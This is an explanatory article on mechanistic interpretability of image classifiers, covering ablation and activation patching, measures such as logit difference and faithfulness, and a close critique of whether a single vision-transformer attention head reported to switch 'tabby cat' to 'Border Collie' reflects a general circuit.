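# Do single-component interventions in image models find general circuits or one-off effects?

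## Image models, their components, and what an intervention is

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training sets the network's millions of numerical weights automatically, so a network can classify well even when its builders have little idea how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained network works by identifying what its parts do.

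Much of this research relies on experiments in which a researcher changes a single internal part of the network, leaves the rest alone, and measures the effect on the output. In one case from March 2024, changing one small part of an image model switched its answer from tabby cat to Border Collie. Results like this suggest a localisation claim, which attributes a behaviour to a named part or a small set of parts. It is much less clear whether such a claim holds for other pictures, other samples of pictures or other methods. Judging that requires knowing what the parts are and what it means to change one.

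### One image through a vision transformer

Today's language models use the transformer, a design first built for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, producing the vision transformer, or ViT. The base-sized version, ViT-B, has 86 million weights.

The model first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. The model then places one more vector, the class token (CLS), in front of these 196. The class token corresponds to no part of the picture and starts from the same learned values every time. Later layers add to it the information used for the final decision. The model also adds a learned position vector to each of the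 197 vectors, because the later layers have no other record of where each patch was in the picture.

The 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two stages. The attention stage moves information between positions. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small two-layer network) then processes each position separately. Neither stage overwrites what came before; each adds its output to it. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors before each stage, a layer does this to its input z:

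z′ = z + attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vectors plus the outputs of every block so far. It makes sense to speak of one part's contribution because that contribution is a term in the sum, and an experimenter can delete or replace that term.

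Each attention stage consists of several attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in ViT-B and so 144 in the whole model. A head does its work in three steps. At every position it computes a short "value" vector (64 numbers in ViT-B) from the residual stream. For each position it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at all positions, with weights that depend on how well the contents of the two positions match. Finally it maps that average back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. For position i,

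head output(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x(j)

where x(j) is the stream at position j, A(i, j) is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. Textbook accounts usually describe the heads' outputs as stacked side by side and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as letting each head add its own output independently.

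A head can copy evidence into the class token from the patches that show an animal's ears and muzzle. After the last layer, a linear classifier converts the class token's vector alone into 1,000 scores called logits. A head in the last layer can therefore influence the answer only through what it adds to the class token, because no later layer can move what it adds to the patches into the class token.

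Convolutional networks, the older family that includes the widely used ResNets, have neither heads nor a class token. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each place. A channel, or a single neuron within one, is therefore the natural thing to change. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that convolutional layers have the two-dimensional layout of a picture built in, while attention can link any patch to any other from the first layer and must learn almost all of that layout from data. ResNets also keep a running sum, but they apply non-linear functions to it, as Elhage and colleagues note, so a channel's contribution does not remain a separate term as a head's does.

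A component can be a neuron, a channel, a head, an MLP block, or a connection between two of these. Changing a head changes what every later block receives from it. To change only the connection from that head to one later block, the experimenter alters the sum that block receives and leaves the input to all the others intact.

### Removing a component, or replacing its value

Ablation means running the network with one component's output replaced by a value that carries no information about the current image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual replacements. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average value over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's value on another input, drawn at random. The component's importance is the difference in performance between the ablated network and the intact one.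 The three methods can give quite different results for the same component, and researchers disagree about which best reflects normal operation.

Testing every head of a ViT-B this way takes 144 ablated runs for each picture. This is practical, and researchers had done the same with language models some years earlier. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the practice to a 2019 study of BERT, a text model that also has 144 heads.

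Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in some chosen respect and copies a component's activation (its output on a given input) from one run into the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three passes through the network. The first is a clean run on an input that produces the behaviour under study, and the second is a corrupted run on an input that lacks the relevant evidence. In the third, the experimenter runs one of these inputs again, replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the other input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

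Researchers can often corrupt a text input by replacing one word. Corrupting an image is harder because the evidence for "zebra" is spread over many patches. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs in which software has outlined the object, cut it out and filled the gap with plausible background, so the corrupted image still shows the savannah but not the zebra. Another option is to use a second photograph that shows a different animal, but then the pose, lighting and background change along with the species.

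The swap can go in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it noising when a corrupted value goes into the clean run, and the question is whether the behaviour breaks. When a clean value goes into the corrupted run they call it denoising, and the question is whether the behaviour comes back. Either way the effect of the component is the difference between two outputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the noising version in a form equivalent to this:

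effect(A; x, x′) = Y(x, with A set to its value on x′) − Y(x, with A left alone)

Here A is the component, x is the clean input, x′ is the corrupted input, and Y is a number the experimenter chooses to measure from the output. Suppose Y is the network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". If Y is 3 on x and −1 after the swap, the effect is −1 − 3 = −4.

The formula includes both x and x′, so the effect depends on the pair of inputs as well as the component. Méloux and colleagues stress this dependence. An effect measured on one pair is a single draw from a distribution, so a general claim about the component must be an average over many pairs, estimated from the pairs tested. The choice of pair also limits what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, which finds components that respond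 to which leader it is but misses those that register only that the sentence is about a political leader. By the same reasoning, a swap between a cat photograph and a dog photograph will miss components that respond equally to both as "furry animals", however much the network relies on them.

A practical precaution is to keep only pairs on which the unaltered network gets both inputs right, because some of the others contain no correct behaviour to restore. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies this filter before patching attention heads one at a time in a model that answers questions about pictures.

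### What to measure

The three common choices for Y can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. The logit difference is one class's raw score, or logit, minus another's. The probability of a class comes from the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to one. A top-1 flip is a yes-or-no measure of whether the highest-scoring class changed.

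Suppose a model can answer only "cat" or "dog", and an intervention on one head always shifts the logit difference by 2 in favour of "dog". On one photograph, "cat" starts 1 logit ahead, so the probability of "dog" rises from 27% to 73% and the answer flips. On a second photograph, "cat" starts 6 logits ahead, so the probability of "dog" rises only from 0.2% to 1.8% and the answer stays "cat", even though the head's contribution was the same. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the logit difference because components add to the residual stream, and what they add translates more or less directly into added logits.

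Their complaint about yes-or-no measures matters a great deal for image models, where a flipped label is the most striking result to show. When many components each contribute a little, the one that pushes the total over the threshold looks like the only one that matters, while others that contribute just as much look irrelevant. A flip is weak evidence of a large effect if the photograph was already close to the boundary, and an easy photograph can keep its label even when the effect is large.

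The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise either when the right class's logit rises or when the wrong class's logit falls. If the network initially scores "dog" far above "cat", almost any damage that flattens the scores will raise "cat" relative to "dog", even without evidence of a cat. With 1,000 classes, the difference between two of them doesn't show whether a third now scores higher than both. Reporting the separate logits alongside the difference solves both problems.

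### Needed, or enough

Removing a component from a working run tests whether the network needs it there. Inserting its clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. A small invented example shows how these two tests differ.

Suppose two heads, A and B, each output 1 when the picture contains a cat and 0 when someone has painted the cat out, and the logit difference (cat minus dog) depends on them in one of three ways.

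| How the heads combine | Logit difference | Cat present | Cat present, A ablated | Cat painted out | Cat painted out, A patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one will do | 4 × max(A, B) − 2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Both are required | 4 × min(A, B) − 2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| They add up | 2A + 2B − 2 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

In the top row, ablating A changes nothing because B is enough to produce the answer, so someone who ran only that test would conclude that A has no role. Yet patching A into the corrupted run restores the answer completely. In the middle row, ablating A destroys the answer, while patching A in has no effect because B is still missing. The two tests agree only when the contributions of A and B add up, and both then attribute half the effect to A.

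Heimersheim and Nanda use the first two arrangements, which they call OR and AND, to argue that noising and denoising are not symmetric. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the additive case and proves in general that both methods recover all the members of additive arrangements, but noising misses some members of OR arrangements and denoising misses some members of AND arrangements. A study that patches in only one direction therefore can't fully recover one of these two structures, and its own results can't show which components it missed.

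Whether a component is needed or enough also depends on the picture and on what the rest of the network is doing. Results from late layers are easy to misread because, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, a clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of all the clean layers before it. Suppose the first eleven layers establish that a picture shows a collie, and one head in the twelfth copies that conclusion into the class token. Patching that head may well be enough to change the answer, even though the head did none of the recognising.

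When one photograph shows a cat and the other a dog, neither is really "corrupted", and a single swap is both a noising and a denoising test. Putting a head's activation from the dog run into the cat run is noising with respect to "cat" and denoising with respect to "dog". If the answer changes to "dog", the inserted activation was enough to change the answer on that photograph. This doesn't show whether the network needs the head to recognise an ordinary dog, or whether it would fail to recognise the cat if the head were removed.

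### Circuits and faithfulness

A behaviour rarely depends on one component, so researchers more often look for a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that they think carries out the behaviour. The standard check is faithfulness, which measures how closely the network's behaviour matches the original when everything outside the circuit is ablated or given corrupted values.

Żukowska and colleagues did this for image classifiers, one class at a time. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly, along with the painted-out versions. Starting from the complete network, they replaced each connection's value in turn with the one from the painted-out picture, and discarded the connection if the logit difference barely changed. They then tested the remaining circuit on classification accuracy, to avoid evaluating it with the same measure they had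 used to select it. In a ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all of the accuracy on their class.

Other researchers want a graded score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing such methods on language models, use

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means the network with every component ablated. Suppose the full network scores +5, the fully ablated one −1 and the circuit alone +4. The faithfulness is then 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. Scores above 1 are possible, because some components work against the right answer and a circuit that leaves them out can beat the network it came from. Mueller and colleagues complain that the literature uses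 one word for two aims here, finding the components that help and finding all those that matter in either direction. They score the two separately.

This formula tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour. To test whether the circuit is necessary, one ablates it and keeps the rest of the network. In that test, a score near 0 means the behaviour collapsed. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* runs both tests on its sets of heads.

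Studies also differ in what they count as "only the circuit." Some keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, and others keep only the specific connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two rules on language models and found that keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A faithfulness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

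If intervening on a single head changes the predicted label, that doesn't yet make the head a circuit in this sense. The rest of the network is still running during the intervention, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the behaviour the head could produce on its own.

### Five things "generalises" can mean

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that activation patching supports conclusions only about the kind of inputs used. Any wider conclusion is a further claim, and "the finding generalises" can mean at least five such claims.

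The most modest claim of generality covers other images of the same classes, such as more tabbies and collies from the same source as the first ones. We can check it by holding the component fixed and measuring its effect on new photographs, or by repeating the whole search on new photographs to see whether it picks out the same component. Méloux and colleagues do the second with language models, rerunning their search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. A component can pass the first check and fail the second if several others would have worked just as well.

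Shifted images show the same classes as the images used for the original finding but differ from them systematically. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit found on photographs of crocodiles on land, which may do badly on crocodiles in water, cartoon crocodiles or crocodiles seen from odd angles. Its test sets include ImageNet-C, which contains ordinary photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Failure on shifted images suggests that the component was responding to something that merely accompanied the class in the original sample.

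An effect found on one pair of classes may not extend to others. If intervening on a head changes tabby to Border Collie, the same intervention might work for any cat and any dog, for any two animals, or only for that pair. We need to know which is true to describe the head's role, and testing a single pair can't tell us.

The last two meanings concern other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. A retrained copy differs only in its random initial weights. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nothing in training would lead head 4 in one copy to have the same function as head 4 in another. Anyone who says that the copy has "the same" head must therefore say in what respect it is the same. Trott proposes five candidates: what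 the head does, how deep in the network it sits, when in training it appears, which other components it works with, and where its weights lie in the space of possible weights.

A different architecture is an even harder test. A larger vision transformer has more layers and more heads, and a ResNet has no heads at all, so a claim about heads cannot carry over to it. A claim about function could, for instance that a small group of components combines information from the animal's face and determines the species late in the network. Models with the same architecture but different training data, such as a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and one trained to match pictures with captions, fall somewhere between a retrained copy and a new architecture. It helps to state which kind of comparison a study made.

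These five are not successive levels, where reaching one means having reached those below it. A head might behave the same way on every picture of a cat, including cartoons, yet have no counterpart in another network trained the same way. Another head could have a recognisable counterpart in every retrained copy but work only on sharp, well-lit photographs.

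## The case of one attention head that switched an image from cat to dog

The switch from tabby cat to Border Collie comes from *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), an AI Alignment Forum post that Sonia Joseph wrote in collaboration with Neel Nanda. The post introduced Prisma, an open-source library for interpretability experiments on image models. Prisma adapts TransformerLens, Nanda's library for studying language models. The cat-dog head was one of several early findings that Joseph used to demonstrate Prisma.

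### What Joseph reported

In a two-sentence account, Joseph reports that patching the class token in one attention head, head 4 in layer 11, changed the network's answer from tabby cat to Border Collie. She adds that the head's output at the class token gathers information from the patches showing the cat's ears and face.

Joseph replaced only head 4's z at the class token. In TransformerLens, z is the head's weighted average of value vectors before the output matrix W_O is applied, and it has 64 numbers in a ViT-B. The patch did not change z for the other heads in the layer, or for head 4 at any other position.

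The post contains little experimental detail, but Joseph published the code in a notebook called Main ViT Demo. The network was an ordinary vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. The image seems to have shown both animals, because Joseph asks whether the head makes the same decision on other images containing both cats and dogs, and suggests studying the patch just to the right of the Border Collie. Her attention maps elsewhere in the post have 50 positions, which matches a 224-pixel image cut into 32-pixel patches (7 × 7 = 49, plus the class token). She doesn't say whether those maps come from the network used in the cat-to-dog experiment.

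Readers can't tell from Joseph's post exactly which model she used, how many pictures she tried, how many heads she searched, what quantity she used to compare them, or how far the scores moved. The flip is the only outcome she reports. A full search of a ViT-B would cover 144 heads, and it would be useful to know whether this head stood out from the other 143 or was just the first that worked.

The source of the inserted value is also unclear, and this gap matters most for interpreting the result. Joseph calls the experiment activation patching, which normally involves a second input. But on the library's code page, *ViT Prisma*, Joseph describes the same demonstration as switching the prediction "with a minimum ablation", which suggests that the intervention removed something. Removing evidence of a cat is a different experiment from inserting evidence of a dog, even if both change the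 prediction to "Border Collie".

These gaps are understandable in a software tutorial. Joseph calls the findings preliminary, and one of Prisma's stated aims is to encourage people to share early, rough results. Still, the gaps limit what others can conclude about the head.

### Which way the head pushes

Joseph describes the head's effect in two opposite ways. In the main text, under the title "Cat-Dog Switch", patching the head changes the answer from tabby cat to Border Collie. In the list of open problems, she calls it the "Cat-Dog Decider Head", where it appears to switch the decision from Border Collie to tabby cat.

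Both descriptions could be right. The second may describe what the head normally does, which is add evidence for the cat. The first would then describe what happens when the patch removes that evidence and the model picks the dog, which is also in the picture. This reading fits the remark about the cat's ears and face and the word "ablation". Joseph doesn't say this explicitly, so it is only the most likely interpretation.

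If it is correct, both nicknames overstate what the head does. A head that decided between cat and dog would push towards "dog" when the picture favoured a dog. A head that only carries cat evidence would add little on such a picture, and other parts of the network would have to supply the evidence for "dog". The patch could have flipped the label by removing cat evidence or by inserting dog evidence, and reporting the tabby and Border Collie logits separately would help to tell which. Removing cat evidence should lower the tabby logit and leave the Border Collie logit roughly unchanged, while inserting dog evidence should raise the Border Collie logit.

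The new answer may also depend more on the picture than on the head. When a network with 1,000 classes loses enough of its evidence for "tabby", its answer becomes the class that was in second place. That class was probably Border Collie here, because the picture also contained one. In a photograph of a tabby alone, second place would more likely go to another ImageNet cat class, such as tiger cat or Egyptian cat. The same patch might then change "tabby" to "tiger cat", which would not suggest that the head distinguishes cats from dogs.

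### The questions Joseph left open

Joseph lists the head among open problems for other researchers. She asks how general it is, including whether it works the same way on other images with both animals. She also asks which parts of the network make up the complete cat-and-dog circuit, in the strict sense. She describes the patch to the right of the Border Collie as a notebook or scratchpad, and suggests training linear probes on it (simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector) to find out how much information about cats and dogs it holds at each layer.

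As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown whether the effect holds for other images, or to have rerun the original experiment. Joseph's demonstration therefore remains the only evidence for the cat-dog head.

Researchers have better tools for finding the full circuit than they did in 2024. In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues published a search method that they described as the first to find circuits made of connections in a vision transformer. Earlier methods picked out important neurons or features without modelling how they feed into one another. The new method could show whether head 4 belongs to the network's circuit for "tabby". But Joseph's question is about two objects competing, and it is less clear that the method could show what decides the network's answer when a tabby and a collie are both in view, because it looks for one class at a time and compares each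 photograph with a version in which the object is missing.

### What a patch in the last layer can show

The head's position matters a lot here. Layer 11 is the last layer if Joseph counted from zero and her network had the usual 12 layers. TransformerLens numbers layers from zero, as do Huang and Chang (2025) in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, whose experiments used an adapted version of Prisma.

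What a last-layer head adds to the class token passes through one MLP block and a final normalisation, and then the classifier turns it into scores. Leaving out the MLP block, and treating the normalisation as division by a fixed number s, the effect of the patch is

change in (cat − dog) ≈ (w_cat − w_dog) · W_O · Δz / s

where Δz is the change in the head's 64 numbers, and w_cat and w_dog are the classifier's weights for the two classes. This is a fixed linear reading of whatever the head delivers, and no recognition takes place in it.

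The head's input vectors have already passed through eleven layers, so the head may only be copying information they already contain about which animal it is. The flip is good evidence that information about the animal reaches the class token through this head, at least for this image, but not that the head itself identified the animal.

Another of Joseph's demonstrations suggests that the network recognises the animal earlier. She took a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet and applied the final classifier to the vector of every patch at every layer, a technique called the logit lens. The classifier labelled the cat a dog on the vectors entering block 9 and a cat on those entering block 10. By the final layer, it labelled the patches over the cat "cat" and those over the toilet "toilet". In a separate demonstration, the network began to distinguish the tabby and collie classes from "banana"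 at the eighth layer, which also fits a progression from recognising an animal to identifying which one it is.

This suggests that the patches encoded the right species before the last layer, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a single photograph, of the cat in the toilet, and not from the one with the collie. In the comments under the post, a reader was surprised by how badly the logit lens did on the earlier layers. Joseph replied that its results there could mislead, because those layers may encode information in a form the final classifier can't read. This is probably less of a problem for blocks 9 and 10, which are close to the classifier.

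Huang and Chang tested more systematically what patching the class token can show. They fine-tuned a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches to count black squares and rectangles until it made no errors on the training or test pictures. Using pairs of pictures with different numbers of shapes, they then copied the class token's whole vector from one run into the other, one layer at a time. The answer changed to the other picture's count only when they did this in the final layers, even though a linear probe could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers. They tentatively suggest that attention is still writing new information into the class token in the middle layers, which weakens the effect of patching it that early.

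The opposite happened in the patches containing the shapes. Adding or removing a shape's vector changed the count only in the early layers. In the middle layers, swapping the vector of a shape present in both pictures could also change the count, even though probes recovered little about the total from such vectors. By the final layers, probes recovered the total from them with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them no longer had any effect. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of pictures.

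Huang and Chang's results make it much less surprising that a late patch to the class token can flip an answer. Replacing the whole class-token vector after the last layer is certain to flip it, because that vector is the classifier's only input. Joseph's result is informative because a single head was enough. Huang and Chang's results can't confirm or contradict that finding, because they moved whole vectors rather than the outputs of single heads, and they used a network retrained for a different task.

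### How close the picture was to flipping

The further ahead "tabby" was to begin with, the more impressive it is that one head was enough. In an invented case, patching a certain head always moves the cat-minus-dog difference by 1.0 towards "dog".

| Picture (invented) | Cat score | Dog score | Difference before | Difference after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog side by side | 12.0 | 11.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | changes to dog |
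| A cat alone | 15.0 | 6.0 | +9.0 | +8.0 | stays cat |

The same effect flips only the picture with the small margin between the two scores. If Joseph's picture did show both animals, both scores were probably high and the margin may well have been small.

A small margin also makes it easier for other heads to produce the same flip. On the first picture, any head that moves the difference by more than 0.6 in the right direction will change the answer, while on the second it would have to move the difference by more than 9. Joseph writes that she found "a single attention head" with this effect, which could mean that only one head had it or that she found at least one that did. On a picture with a narrow margin, the second claim is much weaker than the first.

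The obvious remedy is to report how far the logit difference moved. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), on patching in language models, mainly measures the average fraction of the original logit difference that a patch removes, and argues that this reflects a patch's success better than the share of predictions that flip. But the fraction also varies with the margin, which is a drawback when comparing one head's effect across pictures. In the invented case, the patch removes 167% of the difference on the first picture and 11% on the second. The raw change is 1.0 on both, which shows that the head behaves the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each measure, which would show the raw change, the fraction and the flip together.

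### From one picture to a kind of model

Claims based on this head can range from very narrow to very broad, and each broader claim needs additional evidence.

1. *This head mattered on this picture, or this pair of pictures.* Joseph's result supports this directly. Changing the head's output at the class token changed the answer.

2. *On this picture, the head carries evidence for the cat to the class token.* The remark about ears and face supports this, as does the description of the head as pushing towards "tabby". But a head can attend to a cat's face without its output raising the cat's score, so the claim also needs the separate logits.

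3. *The head pushes the same way on other pictures that contain both animals.* This is Joseph's own open question. A useful answer would give the change in the logit difference on each new picture, since a count of flips would partly measure how many of the pictures had narrow margins.

4. *The head separates cats from dogs.* Here the claim extends to other breeds and to photographs of one animal alone. It would fail if the head turned out to respond to pointed ears, or to tabby markings, or to whatever animal was largest in the picture. A single pair of classes can't rule these out.

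5. *The head is where this network decides between cats and dogs.* The name "Cat-Dog Decider Head" suggests this much, although Joseph puts the name in quotation marks and attaches it to a question. If the species is already present in the vectors that enter layer 11, the claim is false however reliably the head behaves, because the head would be passing on a decision that earlier layers had made.

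6. *Vision transformers of this kind have a cat-dog decider.* Joseph doesn't claim this. She does compare the result with work on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, in which other researchers had found heads with particular roles. That comparison makes it more plausible that heads specialise, but it gives no reason to expect this specialism in another network. Anyone looking for a counterpart would have to search by function, since the label "layer 11, head 4" has no fixed meaning from one trained network to the next.

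## The view that single components have stable, specialised jobs

The most optimistic reading of Joseph's result is that training divides the work of recognition among a network's parts, so that each channel or head does much the same job on every picture. A researcher who knew a component's job could then predict what would go wrong without it. Joseph's head would be an informal example of something other researchers have measured over thousands of pictures.

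The view is attractive partly because it is easy to test. If a component detects beds, removing it should make the network worse at recognising bedrooms but no worse at recognising waterfalls. Several groups have run such tests, and many of the results matched the view's predictions.

### Channels in convolutional networks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) defended this view in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Another group had just reported that channels selective for one class matter no more to overall accuracy than other channels do, and had warned that studying them could mislead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure.

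In one study, researchers trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, and then removed one channel (or "unit") at a time. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Overall accuracy barely reflects these losses because it averages over all 365 classes.

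With so many classes and only 200 test photographs in each, some class will always do worse by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore randomly rotated the layer's axes and erased the new axes one at a time. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single units did. They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one that most harmed a particular class. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference. They seem to have chosen the units using the same photographs on which they measured the damage, which would exaggerate these figures.

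Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided that problem by ranking units on training photographs and testing the effect of removing them on other photographs. They used VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network trained on the same 365 kinds of place, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, although the training data had no labels for any of these. The table gives the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other places, where guessing would score 50%.

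| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The twenty units were both needed and nearly enough for this class. Bau and colleagues repeated the test for every class. On average, accuracy fell to 53.0% when they removed a class's top 20 units, and fell by 3.6 points when they kept only those 20. They also took a unit that responded to aeroplanes and tested it on ImageNet photographs not used in training. A simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. This is very direct evidence for the claim that a component does the same job on new pictures.

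Zhou and colleagues also trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights to look for regularities across them. They used the units of three copies to learn which measurable properties of a unit predict the class it matters to most. On the other two copies, the predictions were right about 39% of the time, with 365 classes to choose from. This suggests that what a unit responds to is a fair guide to its function, though it doesn't show that the copies contained the same units.

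Two of their findings fit this view less well. When they trained the network with dropout in the last convolutional layer, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, class information spread across the whole layer and removing any one unit did much less harm. How specialised the units are therefore depends on how the network is trained. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a human concept were important to many classes. A tree detector, for example, helps the network recognise ski resorts, forests and parks, so its job is stable but not specific to one class.

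### Heads with roles in CLIP

The best-known evidence about attention heads comes from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023). CLIP compares pictures with captions by turning both into vectors in a shared space. Each head's contribution to the picture's vector also lies in that space, so researchers can check which captions it resembles.

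They first checked which blocks contribute directly to the final vector. In the large model, ViT-L, replacing the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total. They ran an algorithm called TextSpan on each of these heads. It starts with 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT, then repeatedly finds the description along which the head's output varies most from picture to picture and removes that direction from the outputs.

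For some heads, nearly all the leading descriptions concern one property. One head's list includes "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen", and other heads have lists of colours, shapes, textures or places. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land. Gandelsman and colleagues reasoned that if some heads carry location, as their descriptions suggest, removing them should reduce these errors. They labelled the heads by hand and replaced the direct contributions of the location heads with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The figures are accuracies on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies least accurately.

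| Model | Intact | Best of five random sets | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The labelled heads beat the random ones in every model, even though five random sets were tried. But a random set produced 10 of the 25 points gained in ViT-L and more than half of the gain in ViT-B. Without the control, an experimenter would have credited the whole gain to the labels.

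Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged that they measured only what a head adds directly to the final vector, not what it changes in later blocks. They also found no clear role for many heads. Some of these may do nothing coherent, some may have roles that the list of descriptions didn't cover, and some may have a role only in combination with other heads.

A follow-up, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024), applied TextSpan to six models in this family. It again found heads for location, surroundings and colour, and larger models were generally easier to interpret. Its example of a colour head is head 8 in layer 21, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues list head 11 in layer 22. We would expect this difference if the same roles recur in different positions.

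### Three heads for each class

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, ran an experiment much closer to Joseph's. They used her Prisma library and a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, and the class they illustrated was tabby cat. Their network was trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with many more classes, and then on the usual 1,000 classes.

For each class, they took 200 training photographs and recorded the vector that each head added to the class token. They compared these vectors with the classifier's weights for that class using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The three heads with the highest average similarity formed the "module" for that class. For tabby cat, the module was in the last layers. They then multiplied the three heads' output by a number s, varying s from 1 (no change) through 0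 (removal) to −1 (sign reversed).

Accuracy on the target class, averaged over all the ImageNet classes, fell quickly to about zero as s decreased, while accuracy over the whole validation set fell much less. Su and colleagues found that changing some modules did more collateral damage than changing others, and suggest that the network also loses the ability to recognise similar things. If so, reversing the heads for one kind of shark would also damage recognition of other sharks.

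This looks like very strong evidence for specialised heads, but the way they chose the heads accounts for much of it. With the same simplifications as in the formula for Joseph's patch, the intervention changes the score for class c by

change in score(c) ≈ (s − 1) · w_c · (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) / σ

where w_c is the classifier's weights for the class, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are what the three heads add to the class token, and σ stands for the final normalisation. Su and colleagues chose these heads because their outputs point in the direction of w_c, so on a typical photograph of the class each product w_c · a is positive. Setting s to 0 must then lower the score, and setting it to −1 must lower it by twice as much. The later blocks could in principle undo this, and a head can point in the right direction while adding very little, so the result wasn't guaranteed. It was close to guaranteed, though.

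Reversal is also a much harsher test than removal. Suppose that "tabby" scores 12 on a photograph and "tiger cat" scores 9, and that the three heads supply 4 of the tabby points and 2 of the tiger cat points. Removing the heads leaves scores of 8 and 7, so the answer is still "tabby", but reversing them leaves 4 and 5, so the answer changes to "tiger cat". The reversed heads supply evidence against "tabby", which they would not normally do on such a picture. A collapse at −1 therefore shows that the experimenter can control the answer through these heads, but it does not establish whether such control reveals a mechanism.

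The limited damage to other classes is more informative. The selection could have picked three heads that write out whatever class is present, and reversing those would have ruined recognition of all 1,000 classes. Reversing the three tabby heads didn't do this, which is evidence that they specialise to some degree.

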